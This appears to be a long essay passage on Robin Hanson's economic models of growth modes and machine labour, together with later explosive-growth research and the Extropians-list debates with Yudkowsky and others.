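Growth per person is then g = 0.34 × 10% − 1.4% = 2%, and the market return is 5%. In general, g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s). The paper prints a different formula, s·(p − n)/(i − a·s). When a = 1, this gives total growth, g + n, which is 3.4% in this example.

As *s* approaches *i*, the denominator approaches zero. With the other 1995 values unchanged, the equations give:

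| Share of capital making more capital | Return needed on the worst project | Market return | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

These are the paper's two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and the market return barely moves. Between the first two rows, saving rises by nine points and the market return by less than two. In the fast mode, saving has almost reached its limit, so further improvements in technology raise returns and growth instead. Between the last two rows, saving rises by four points and the market return by 64.

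### Why brilliant projects are not enough

Hanson argued that a few extremely profitable projects are not enough to raise growth in the slow mode, because competition uses up their profits in advance. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but rivals had earlier spent heavily in an open race for that position because they could see how much it would be worth. Investors also start a project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting. A technology that people see coming may therefore have no effect on growth if it makes only a moderate number of projects much better. To raise growth, it has to create so many good projects that even the worst one undertaken returns much more than before.

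Racing does not always waste money in this way, because competing teams may discover different things and others may learn from the losers. The argument also assumes that investors can foresee the prize, which they could not do if the threshold were as sudden as Yudkowsky proposed.

Hanson thought bottlenecks made it unlikely that a technology would be useful almost everywhere, as it would have to be to improve the worst project in the world. Production needs land, energy, machines, many kinds of skill, distribution, advertising, legal decisions and official approval. An input that improves more slowly than the rest eventually limits how fast the whole process improves. If electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would save little at first, because most of what they paid was for transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training people to understand both computers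 and a particular business was not.

Hanson concluded that no single new technology was likely to push the economy quickly into the fast mode, but that many together might do it in about a century and a half. He based this timing on his estimates that saving had come 13% of the way to its limit by 1750, 34% by 1825, 50% by 1905 and 68% by 1995. A straight line through these figures reaches 100% around 2150.

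The forecast is less well supported than the equations. Hanson inferred those percentages from growth rates; nobody measured them. In his model, each is total growth divided by the market return, for example 3.4/5 in 1995. The figure for 1750 uses data from only two countries. World population growth has fallen below 1% a year since 1995, and if consumption per person still grew at 2%, the ratio would now be about 58%, lower than it was then.

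The more lasting part of the paper is Hanson's challenge to anyone who believed in a particular technology to explain, "in standard economic terminology", why it would improve nearly all forms of capital. He tried to do this himself within a few months.

### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

In October 1996, in a message that Hanson quoted, Finney asked the Extropians list whether the economy could grow as fast as computers improve if it became much more closely tied to them. Hanson announced a formal answer, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on 30 September 1998. The paper's title later changed slightly, and economists usually cite a 2001 version.

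Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* depends on a distinction between complements and substitutes. A machine complements a worker when it makes the worker's labour more valuable, as the carriage did for the horse, and substitutes for the worker when it does the work instead, as the car did. For two centuries machines had mostly raised wages, and many economists expected that to continue. Hanson argued that the same machines could be both complements and substitutes. A computer that takes over one job displaces the person who did it but raises the value of every job that still needs a person. While computers do few jobs, the rise in value is the larger effect and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, displacement can outweigh it and wages can fall.

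World output in his simplest model is

Y = T·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where *T* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them. At first the machines cost too much and nobody builds them. Their price keeps falling until a machine worker earns enough to repay whoever paid for it, and after that firms can add workers as fast as they can build them.

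Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. When only humans do the human jobs, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

When machines can do those jobs, labour stops growing with the population and starts growing with the supply of computers. Its 0.25 therefore moves from the second term to the third:

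(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

In the second case, general technology still advances by 1% a year and computer prices fall as fast as before, but cheaper computers now affect 27% of the economy's inputs instead of 2%. The economy even comes to grow faster than computer prices fall, because part of the extra output pays for more machines, factories and training.

| Assumption | Growth a year | World product doubles in |
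|---|---|---|
| Humans do all the human jobs | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do all of them | 45% | 18 months |
| Humans keep a fifth of labour's original weight | 31% | 27 months |
| As in the second row, with α, β and γ each a fifth higher | about 150% | under 6 months |

Hanson called these estimates conservative, and the last row shows what he meant. His three exponents add up to 0.77. The remaining 0.23 acts like an input that never grows, such as land, and slows the growth of everything else. Raising the exponents by a fifth shrinks this remainder to less than 0.08 and cuts the doubling time by two-thirds. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 45%.

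### How far wages fall

In this model, people's wages follow the price of the machines that compete with them. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, its price halves every two years, and interest is 5%. Under Hanson's equation, the machine must earn about $40,000 a year, of which $5,000 covers interest and nearly $35,000 covers its loss of value as newer machines get cheaper. A person who does the same work can't charge more. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and the wage is $20,000. After ten years, the wage is about $1,250, which might not be enough to keep a person alive.

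Output has meanwhile grown by a factor of about 90. The number of machine workers grows even faster, at roughly 80% a year, so the average worker produces and earns less and less. This is the population explosion of the 1994 paper, expressed in equations. As before, the people who own capital can become very rich.

Hanson noted that wages need not fall, because people might pay for services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of having a real human servant. If demand for these services stays a constant share of the economy, human wages rise along with world output. In the third row of the table, they would grow by nearly 30% a year.

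It is unrealistic to suppose that machines will become able to do every job at once, so Hanson also ranked all jobs by how large an advantage humans have over machines in them. Machines first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, then move steadily up the ranking. This version gives much the same results, but it also shows how long the change might take. If the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Output per person would have to grow by an average of 22% a year during that time.

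### How June's doubts fit September's result

In October 2004 Finney reposted an essay in which Hanson predicted that uploads or other machine workers would hugely accelerate economic growth. He asked how this fitted with Hanson's earlier view that a single technology was unlikely to move the economy into a new growth mode.

Hanson gave most of an answer in the same essay. Space colonies and new energy sources could not do it, he wrote, because people spend only a small part of their budgets on things like land and energy, while 70% of world income goes to human labour. His test in June was whether a technology would raise the return on the worst project anyone undertakes. Cheap electricity fails that test because electricity is the main cost of few projects. A machine that can do almost any job passes because nearly every project, including the worst one, needs workers. It would also remove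 the bottleneck he had complained about in June, the slow training of skilled people.

The two papers therefore share a theory but consider different technologies. In June Hanson considered inventions like the computer, which improve one input and leave the others scarce. In September he assumed an invention that makes the scarcest input as easy to produce as the rest. In 2000, in *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing*, Hanson announced a talk that joined this model to his work on the long-run history of growth. By 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he was describing human-level machine intelligence as the sort of enabling tool a great speedup would require.

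Some of Hanson's caution in June still applies to the September model. The model assumes that firms can produce machines and all other capital instantly and put them to work at once, whereas in June he thought the world economy took a long time to absorb even very useful technologies. The savers in the June equations would also want a market return of about 46% a year when the economy grew by 45%. The September model allows for this, since it only requires interest rates to stay constant while growth is steady, but a rise in rates from 5% to 46% would upset existing loans and investment plans. The model compares the two steady states and barely covers the years between them.

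### Objections on the Extropians list

Doug Bailey asked why technology in the model was exogenous, meaning that it improved at a fixed rate whatever happened in the economy. A booming economy full of artificial researchers would presumably invent things faster. Hanson replied that models in which growth feeds back into technology easily produce big changes, and that economists agree less about how to build them. He had avoided them so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the result.

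The later version of the paper shows that he was right about such models. It includes a simple one in which technology improves with accumulated experience, set up to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. When machines take over enough work to lower the human weight from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months, compared with 14 years in the exogenous version. At 0.24, the experience-based model has no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end. A model this sensitive to a 4% change in the weight can't give a believable number. But the result does suggest that if Hanson's main model is wrong about research, it makes growth too slow.

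Bailey also thought that machines could manage capital better than human executives. Hanson answered that the model already covered such gains, unless there was a particular reason to expect them to come faster than before. Bailey's suggestion seems to be such a reason, and it is another effect that the exogenous model leaves out.

Joe Jenkins objected that Hanson had assumed slavery, and wondered whether the machines would put up with seeing thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson said his results were the same whether or not machines owned themselves, since a free machine paying off a loan for its own hardware has to earn just as much as an enslaved one. He accepted that governments might step in, but thought the first task was to work out what would happen if they didn't.

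Mike Lorrey argued that if the machines were slaves, humanity would live like an aristocracy on their output, so the paper was wrong to predict poverty. Hanson answered that he had not predicted "poverty for all", and that his model was consistent with humans receiving all of the world's consumption or no more per head than a machine. This is a fair description, but it means the model doesn't predict whether most people would be rich or poor, which is what most would want to know. Ten years into the fast phase, someone who owned a fixed share of the world's capital would be about 90 times richer, while someone who lived on wages alone would earn about a thirtieth as much as before. Which group most people belonged to would depend on property, inheritance and taxes.

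Yudkowsky called Hanson's scenario a "Weak Singularity", apparently because the machines multiply without becoming much cleverer than people, and considered it improbable. If it did happen, he expected it to lead to war that would kill a significant fraction of humanity. He cited a paper by Mark Gubrud, who argued that fully automated arms production would push evenly matched rivals into striking first. Hanson doubted that faster technological change had made wars worse, and asked how Gubrud's prediction contradicted his own. The prediction did not contradict Hanson's equations, but their steady growth path assumes that nothing destroys the capital, so such a war would make them irrelevant.

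### Explosive growth in later models

Growth economists have since taken up the same mechanism. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) credit Hanson with observing that full automation can happen without a sudden breakthrough. If engineers can build machines that do all human work, then however expensive those machines are, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. After that, growth speeds up and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

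They also borrow his treatment of natural resources. If land and similar inputs receive a fixed share of income and everything else can accumulate, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by that share. At a land share of 5%, progress of 1% a year supports growth of 20%. In today's economy, where capital that can accumulate earns only about a third of income, the same progress supports growth of about 1.5%. The 0.23 share that Hanson left unnamed played the same role as land does here, and with a share of 5% his economy would have grown far faster.

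Trammell and Korinek are less definite than Hanson about wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, technical progress improves only the machines, and some resource is fixed, wages fall towards zero, much as Hanson said. Without the fixed resource, wages stagnate. If people and machines remain even slightly different in what they do well, wages can rise quickly, because a small number of people would be working with an enormous amount of capital. They compare the arrival of robots to immigration, which can hurt workers with the same skills as the newcomers and help the rest.

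Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth can become explosive, which they define as more than 30% a year, without any fall in computer prices. In one of their models, technology does not improve, but the economy can invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital. If the hardware for an AI worker costs $15,000, which assumes software as efficient as the human brain, a saving rate of about 20%, normal for Western countries, is enough for explosive growth. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. Their main doubts are about regulation and inputs that nobody can expand quickly, such as energy and land.

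Bottlenecks remain the most serious objection, and how much they matter depends on the choice of production function. In the one Hanson chose in 1998, an abundance of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines take over 95% of tasks and do a thousand times as much of each, while people do the other 5% as before. With Hanson's type of function, output rises about 700-fold. But if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half instead of one, output rises less than 20-fold, and no further improvement in the machines can raise it beyond 20-fold.

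Much recent work takes the second view. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI could in principle cause a singularity by replacing people in research, but that hard-to-improve sectors would keep growth within bounds. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar conclusion in 2026, since slow-improving human labour holds back the tasks that machines have already taken over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) places the bottleneck in physical work. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. People doing such tasks would earn more and more as the rest of the economy expanded, the opposite of Hanson's falling wages. With unlimited computing power, however, the argument works only if some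 essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost, and nobody has identified one.

The bottleneck can also move. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour may be complements at any moment, as Jones and Tonetti suppose, but growing stocks of data and capital keep turning human tasks into machine tasks. Data and capital together produce runaway growth because each helps to build up the other, while either alone produces only finite growth.

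*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, comes closest to combining Hanson's mechanism with Yudkowsky's. The paper models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Automation strengthens a technological feedback loop, in which better software and hardware make further research more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough.

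Yudkowsky described the technological loop in seed AI, though its returns can now be measured, and Hanson described the economic loop in 1998. The result needs so little automation outside software that it favours Yudkowsky on speed, but not on locality, because the model's sectors are whole industries.

So far the statistics show little of either loop. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek report that economic growth is not rising and that capital and labour are still complements. They add that this can't rule out a sudden change that starts in research, since such a change would give hardly any advance warning in economic data. Hanson's version should give more warning, because wages and investment would shift as machines took over one kind of job after another. That warning could still be short, since in his example machines went from a quarter of job types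 to three-quarters in four years.

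## Growth modes: economic history as a series of accelerations

Hanson's model of machine labour describes how growth could jump to a much higher rate, and in the same year he looked for evidence that it had jumped before. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times in 2000) divides the last two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry. Within each era, or "growth mode", the world economy doubled at roughly regular intervals. Growth in each new mode was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and Hanson asked what would follow if the pattern continued.

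### Two million years of world product

Economists have direct estimates of world product for only the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long used population to extend them back to one million BC. Most people in the past lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to total output. De Long estimated income per person from the rate of population growth, assuming a linear relation between the two.

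Hanson used De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced De Long's three older figures, which came from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, with two newer population estimates. One, from genetic research by John Hawks and colleagues, was about 10,000 people around two million BC. The other was about half a million people sometime between one million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson entered it at 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points, and its unit is the output of one person living at subsistence level.

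### Two ways to join the modes

Hanson's first model adds exponential terms together. A fast-growing term starts out far too small to notice, but eventually it overtakes the slower ones and sets the pace for the whole economy. With four terms, Hanson got this fit:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 |
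| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 |

The sum had an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, a single curve of ever-faster growth that reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%. But the sum's third term has no obvious historical meaning. It seems to be there only because a plain sum would otherwise switch too abruptly from farming to industry.

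His second model, which he preferred, has three terms and lets each switch be sharp or gradual. It combines two modes *x* and *y* with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. If *a* is very large, the economy follows whichever mode is bigger. The closer *a* is to zero, the longer the transition lasts. This is because the combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, and when *a* is small these weights shift slowly even if *y* is growing much faster than *x*.

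| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product | Value of *a* on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

This model has as many adjustable numbers as the first and a slightly lower average error, 1.7%. Measured in doublings, its transition to industry is much slower than its transition to farming. The weight on farming rises from a quarter to three-quarters in about 1,200 years, little more than one of farming's doublings. The same shift towards industry takes over 200 years, or 34 of industry's doublings. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

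The version of the paper that Hanson circulated in March 2000 had industry overtaking farming in 2019, which puzzled Finney. Farmers were already a tiny part of the American population, and he doubted that world agriculture still produced more than world industry. He also thought a doubling time of 6.3 years was too short. Hanson replied that growth halfway through a transition is only half as fast as it will be at the end, so a current doubling time of about 15 years fits the model.

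In the May version, Hanson no longer took "farming" and "industry" literally. He looked for something that had been growing at the new rate before the economy did, and found it in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

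### From a 144-fold speed-up to two weeks

The economy doubled every 909 years under farming and doubles every 6.3 years under industry, which is 144 times as fast. If the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor, the economy will double every 2.3 weeks. If the factor is instead 246, as it was between hunting and farming, it will double every 1.3 weeks.

For a third case, Hanson went back before humans. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, some 550 million years ago. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast, and if the next jump were equally large, the new doubling time would be 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". His first model gives a much less precise estimate because its jumps include the small ones into and out of the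 unnamed third mode. Under that model, the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

To estimate a date, he assumed that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each mode. Industry has already gone through more doublings than either hunting or farming did, so the preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts sixteen doublings, as the brain era did, the transition comes in 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

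As a check, Hanson fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the twentieth century. World product rose 37-fold, and the four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES model predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because, without the later data, it dated industry's takeover to about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the CES model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

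By 1900 the transition to industry was well under way, so this test doesn't show whether the method can predict a new mode. Someone applying it in 1700, knowing only the two earlier jumps, would have divided 909 years by 152 or 246 and predicted a doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years for the next mode, close to Hanson's 6.3. But if they had also assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, they would have expected the next mode to take over only around AD 3200.

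The CES model implies that world product should have risen about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that it only doubled. De Long's figures allow for improvements in product quality that ordinary statistics miss, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, growth has not sped up towards the six-year doubling time on which the two-week forecast is based. A 144-fold speed-up from the actual doubling time of 19 years would give a doubling time of seven weeks.

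### How the forecast moved

Hanson first announced the idea to the Extropians in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), and returned to it in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). His forecast changed as he revised the paper:

| Date | Doubling time of the next mode | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| March 2000 | weeks, not years | within the next century |
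| May 2000 | perhaps as short as two weeks | within the next century |
| December 2000 | days, not years | within the next century |
| June 2008 | a week to a month | perhaps overdue, or by about 2075 |

The June 1998 range is close to what the four exponentials still gave in May 2000. The narrower forecasts came from the CES model, and their apparent precision comes in good part from the new prehistoric figures. In March 2000, the CES model needed two prehistoric modes, and the second was only about ten times as fast as the first. A jump of that size would give the next mode a doubling time of about seven months. After Hanson replaced Deevey's numbers with two newer population estimates, the model needed only one hunting mode, and the small jump disappeared. In April, Hanson wrote that each mode had been over a hundred times as fast as the one before, if brain growth counted as a mode, and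 called his forecast "a fantastic and radical prediction".

The December version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, gives the shortest doubling time, but its abstract is more cautious, saying that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear.

Hanson's June 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum brought the argument to a much larger audience. He wrote that the economy doubled every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, about 60 times as fast, and that growth under farming had been about 250 times as fast as under hunting. He concluded that a similar speed-up would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. These figures do not quite fit together, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. A week to a month is roughly what the same factors give from a doubling time of six years. The date of 2075 has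 a similar problem, because it requires six more doublings, which at 15 years each would take until almost 2100. Both forecasts make sense if industrial growth is still speeding up, as it is in the CES model, but Hanson describes it in the essay as approaching a steady doubling time of 15 years.

The published opening was also bolder than Hanson had intended. It says he expects a break "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His last draft, which he posted on his blog, said only that a break "just as dramatic" may come.

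### Neither a cause nor a place

Hanson's curves show that growth sped up, but not why. He suggested that a faster mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, a larger economy simply has more chances to discover a new mode. Neither version identifies the next mode. Hanson thought the most likely candidate was machines that replace human labour. But in its main case, his model of them gave a doubling time of 18 months, more than thirty times as long as the two weeks he had projected from past growth modes.

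The model also can't show whether the next mode would be local. A series for world product, like a chart of computing prices, looks the same whether one project or thousands of firms produce the growth. Hanson's account of a transition even allows a local start, since a new sector grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy, perhaps for a long time, before it is large enough to affect the total.

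### One continuous acceleration

Others have described the same history as a single process in which growth keeps getting faster. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did this for population in a 1960 article in *Science*, using 24 estimates that covered nearly two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their formula, in which *t* is the year:

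P = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, in November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, a doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that a doubling would take five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

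The article was titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the article allowed an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. According to Shendruk, the formula held until the 1990s, but the world population's percentage growth rate had peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

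In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for this kind of growth. A larger population has more ideas, and better ideas produce more food. As long as incomes stay near subsistence, the extra food supports more people, who have still more ideas. Unlike Hanson's model, Kremer's includes a cause of the acceleration. It may also explain why the acceleration stopped, since richer people began to have fewer children in the twentieth century.

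Roodman applied the idea to world product, with random shocks added to represent events such as plagues and wars. Without the shocks, his equation is essentially

growth rate = s·y^B

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. This is the growth equation from the discussion of Good's explosion, with k equal to 1 + B, so output runs away to infinity if B is above zero. Kremer's data on population gave a B of 1.22, and Roodman found 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar relation in De Long's figures, equivalent to a B of between 0.5 and 0.75.

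With a B of 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, so the next few would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and the series would reach infinity in about 2060. Roodman's median date for infinity is earlier, 2047, because growth since 1990 has been slower than his fitted curve implies and his model projects a return to the curve.

In a plainer account for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then crashed.

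Roodman's own tests give Hanson's view some support. When he fitted the model to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier figures to the data. A smooth acceleration with random shocks therefore does not fully account for the industrial revolution. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) likewise finds that population growth was hyperbolic only after about 1700, not throughout history.

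But Roodman also points out that Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too small for anyone to detect. Two million years ago, the farming term would have been some 2,200 doublings below its level in 4856 BC, far less than the output of one person. The model makes sense only if each mode starts at some later point, but the equations don't include starting dates.

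The two pictures also have similar implications. If each mode lasts for about nine doublings and the next is 150 times as fast, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would give way after about four months to one in which it doubles every couple of hours. An endless series of such modes would reach infinity almost at once. Hanson did not predict this, because he expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades. Even a slow new mode, with a doubling time of two years, would complete twenty doublings in forty years.

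### A sample of two or three

The forecast depends on only three jumps. Two are between economies, and the third compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. Hanson assumed that the next jump would come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Even if it does, its size can't be predicted precisely from three cases. There is an even chance that it would be the largest or smallest of the four, and so fall outside the earlier range of 144 to 246. This assumes that another jump happens, which can't be inferred from the sample.

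The data are weakest for the hunting mode. Growth from 10,000 people to about 4 million in two million years is a little under nine doublings, or one every 230,000 years on average. Starting from 100,000 people would lengthen the average only to about 375,000 years. The assumption of steady growth matters far more. If the population had stayed flat until 100,000 years before farming and then grown 400-fold, it would have doubled every 11,600 years. Farming would then have grown only 13 times as fast as hunting, and a similar jump today would give a doubling time of about six months. Hawks and colleagues could not reject exponential growth over the period, but they did not show that it happened.

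Later figures are not much better. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviewed six long-run population datasets and called the approach behind all of them "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied many of De Long's numbers, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "just pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early estimates.

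Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of this evidence. Garfinkel questioned whether growth had been hyperbolic. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and found little sign in archaeological data that growth sped up steadily before modern times. He thought a one-off change around the industrial revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

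That only partly supports Hanson's growth modes. If nobody knows how fast the economy grew under farming, nobody knows whether it grew at a steady rate or whether it grew 144 times as fast under industry.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel. He accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too uncertain to show an acceleration, since a 50% error in the AD 1 figure would be enough to remove it. But he thought three separate exponentials were a worse starting hypothesis than continuous acceleration, because they have more adjustable parameters and so should fit better even if they are wrong, yet they fit the relatively good data since 1500 badly. He suspected that people took them seriously mainly because of a folk belief in two great revolutions.

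Christiano's point about adjustable numbers also applies to Hanson's comparison of 1.8% with 10%. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. The CES model fits the centuries since 1500 better than plain exponentials do, but it uses a number that Hanson chose to fit that one transition.

Other readers distrusted the whole exercise. When the economist Arnold Kling linked to the 2008 essay on Econlib, a commenter dismissed it as mathematical extrapolation, arguing that earlier revolutions had gone from nothing to something, so a later one could not be as large in percentage terms. Kling replied to another reader that the growth of the past fifty years would have looked ridiculously fast in 1500. Hanson had similarly argued that such predictions would have seemed just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. This is a good answer to the objection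 that the forecast sounds absurd, but it is not evidence for the particular number.

Most of these objections still allow the more modest conclusion that another acceleration is plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky found no strong reason to think that growth modes follow a regular pattern, though he considered Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He argued that an explosion in growth this century is plausible whether past growth accelerated continuously or in steps. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly argues that it would be overconfident to rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up greatly over the long run for reasons that nobody fully understands.

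### The outside view

On 20 June 2008 Hanson used the growth modes in an argument about how to forecast. *Outside View of Singularity* borrows a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo between judging a project by imagining the steps and obstacles ahead (the "inside view") and judging it by how similar projects turned out (the "outside view"). People prefer the inside view, Hanson wrote, and forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. He thought almost everything written about the singularity had this fault.

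His similar cases were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he drew much the same forecast from them as in the IEEE Spectrum essay. The outside view therefore still led him to expect rapid change, but he used it to argue against the fear that an AI in somebody's basement might take over the world within weeks.

For this he needed something the growth curves lack, which was evidence about who gains from a new mode. He argued that early adopters had gained less each time, for three reasons:

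- Each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations, so a group that leads for some fraction of a doubling time has fewer generations in which to outgrow the others.
- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its first owners replacing everyone else.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas. Britain began the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on everyone else.

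Hanson admitted that the first reason depends on how long a generation is. The economy took about 9,000 human generations to double under hunting, about 36 under farming, and less than one under industry. If machines could copy themselves in a day, an economy that doubled every two weeks would take fourteen machine generations to double, so the number of generations per doubling would rise instead of continuing to fall.

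He considered the other two trends fairly robust, but each is a general impression from three or four cases, not a measurement. Both also depend on the leader's methods spreading to rivals. A commenter on the post objected that rivals could easily see and copy a farm or a factory, whereas the owner of an AI could keep its code on a private server. This is an inside-view argument, but it can't be dismissed just because it looks at details, since the spread of methods is what kept the earlier advantages small.

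Yudkowsky thought, for his own reasons, that the analogy with farming and industry failed. In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he also questioned the method of predicting from a reference class. Another writer had classed belief in the singularity with beliefs that a new world is coming, which by that writer's count had never come true. Hanson classed the singularity with growth transitions and concluded that it was nearly due. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's reference class with one of its own.

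Past cases can still be useful despite this criticism, but anyone who relies on them has to justify the choice of class by how the new case works. Even the cases on Hanson's list can support different conclusions. One of them is the arrival of humans, when one species outgrew all its relatives and kept the gains to itself. Hanson saw it as an early point in a trend towards smaller advantages, while Yudkowsky thought it was the best available guide to what happens when a new kind of mind appears.

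## The 1998 exchange over how fast self-improvement would run

In September 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued over which past cases count. Hanson was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, and Yudkowsky was a teenager. Hanson had planned a different debate, for which he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). They included Good, Moravec, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and De Long, whose figures Hanson used for his growth modes. None of these five was among the thirteen who sent comments, so several people who could have made a technical case for a fast transition took no part.

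Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, scheduled an open discussion on the Extropians list for 6 to 19 September, though his later introduction gives the 20th as the last day. He passed on Vinge's warning that university work might make his replies slow or brief. Hanson opened the discussion with *Singularity discussion has begun*, asking everyone to focus on a few central issues.

On 7 September Hanson named speed as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman machines and transform the world sometime in the next billion years. But Vinge claimed that the machines would arrive within decades and that the transformation would take only a few more years. Hanson thought that such a radical claim about timing needed an argument and that Vinge had barely given one.

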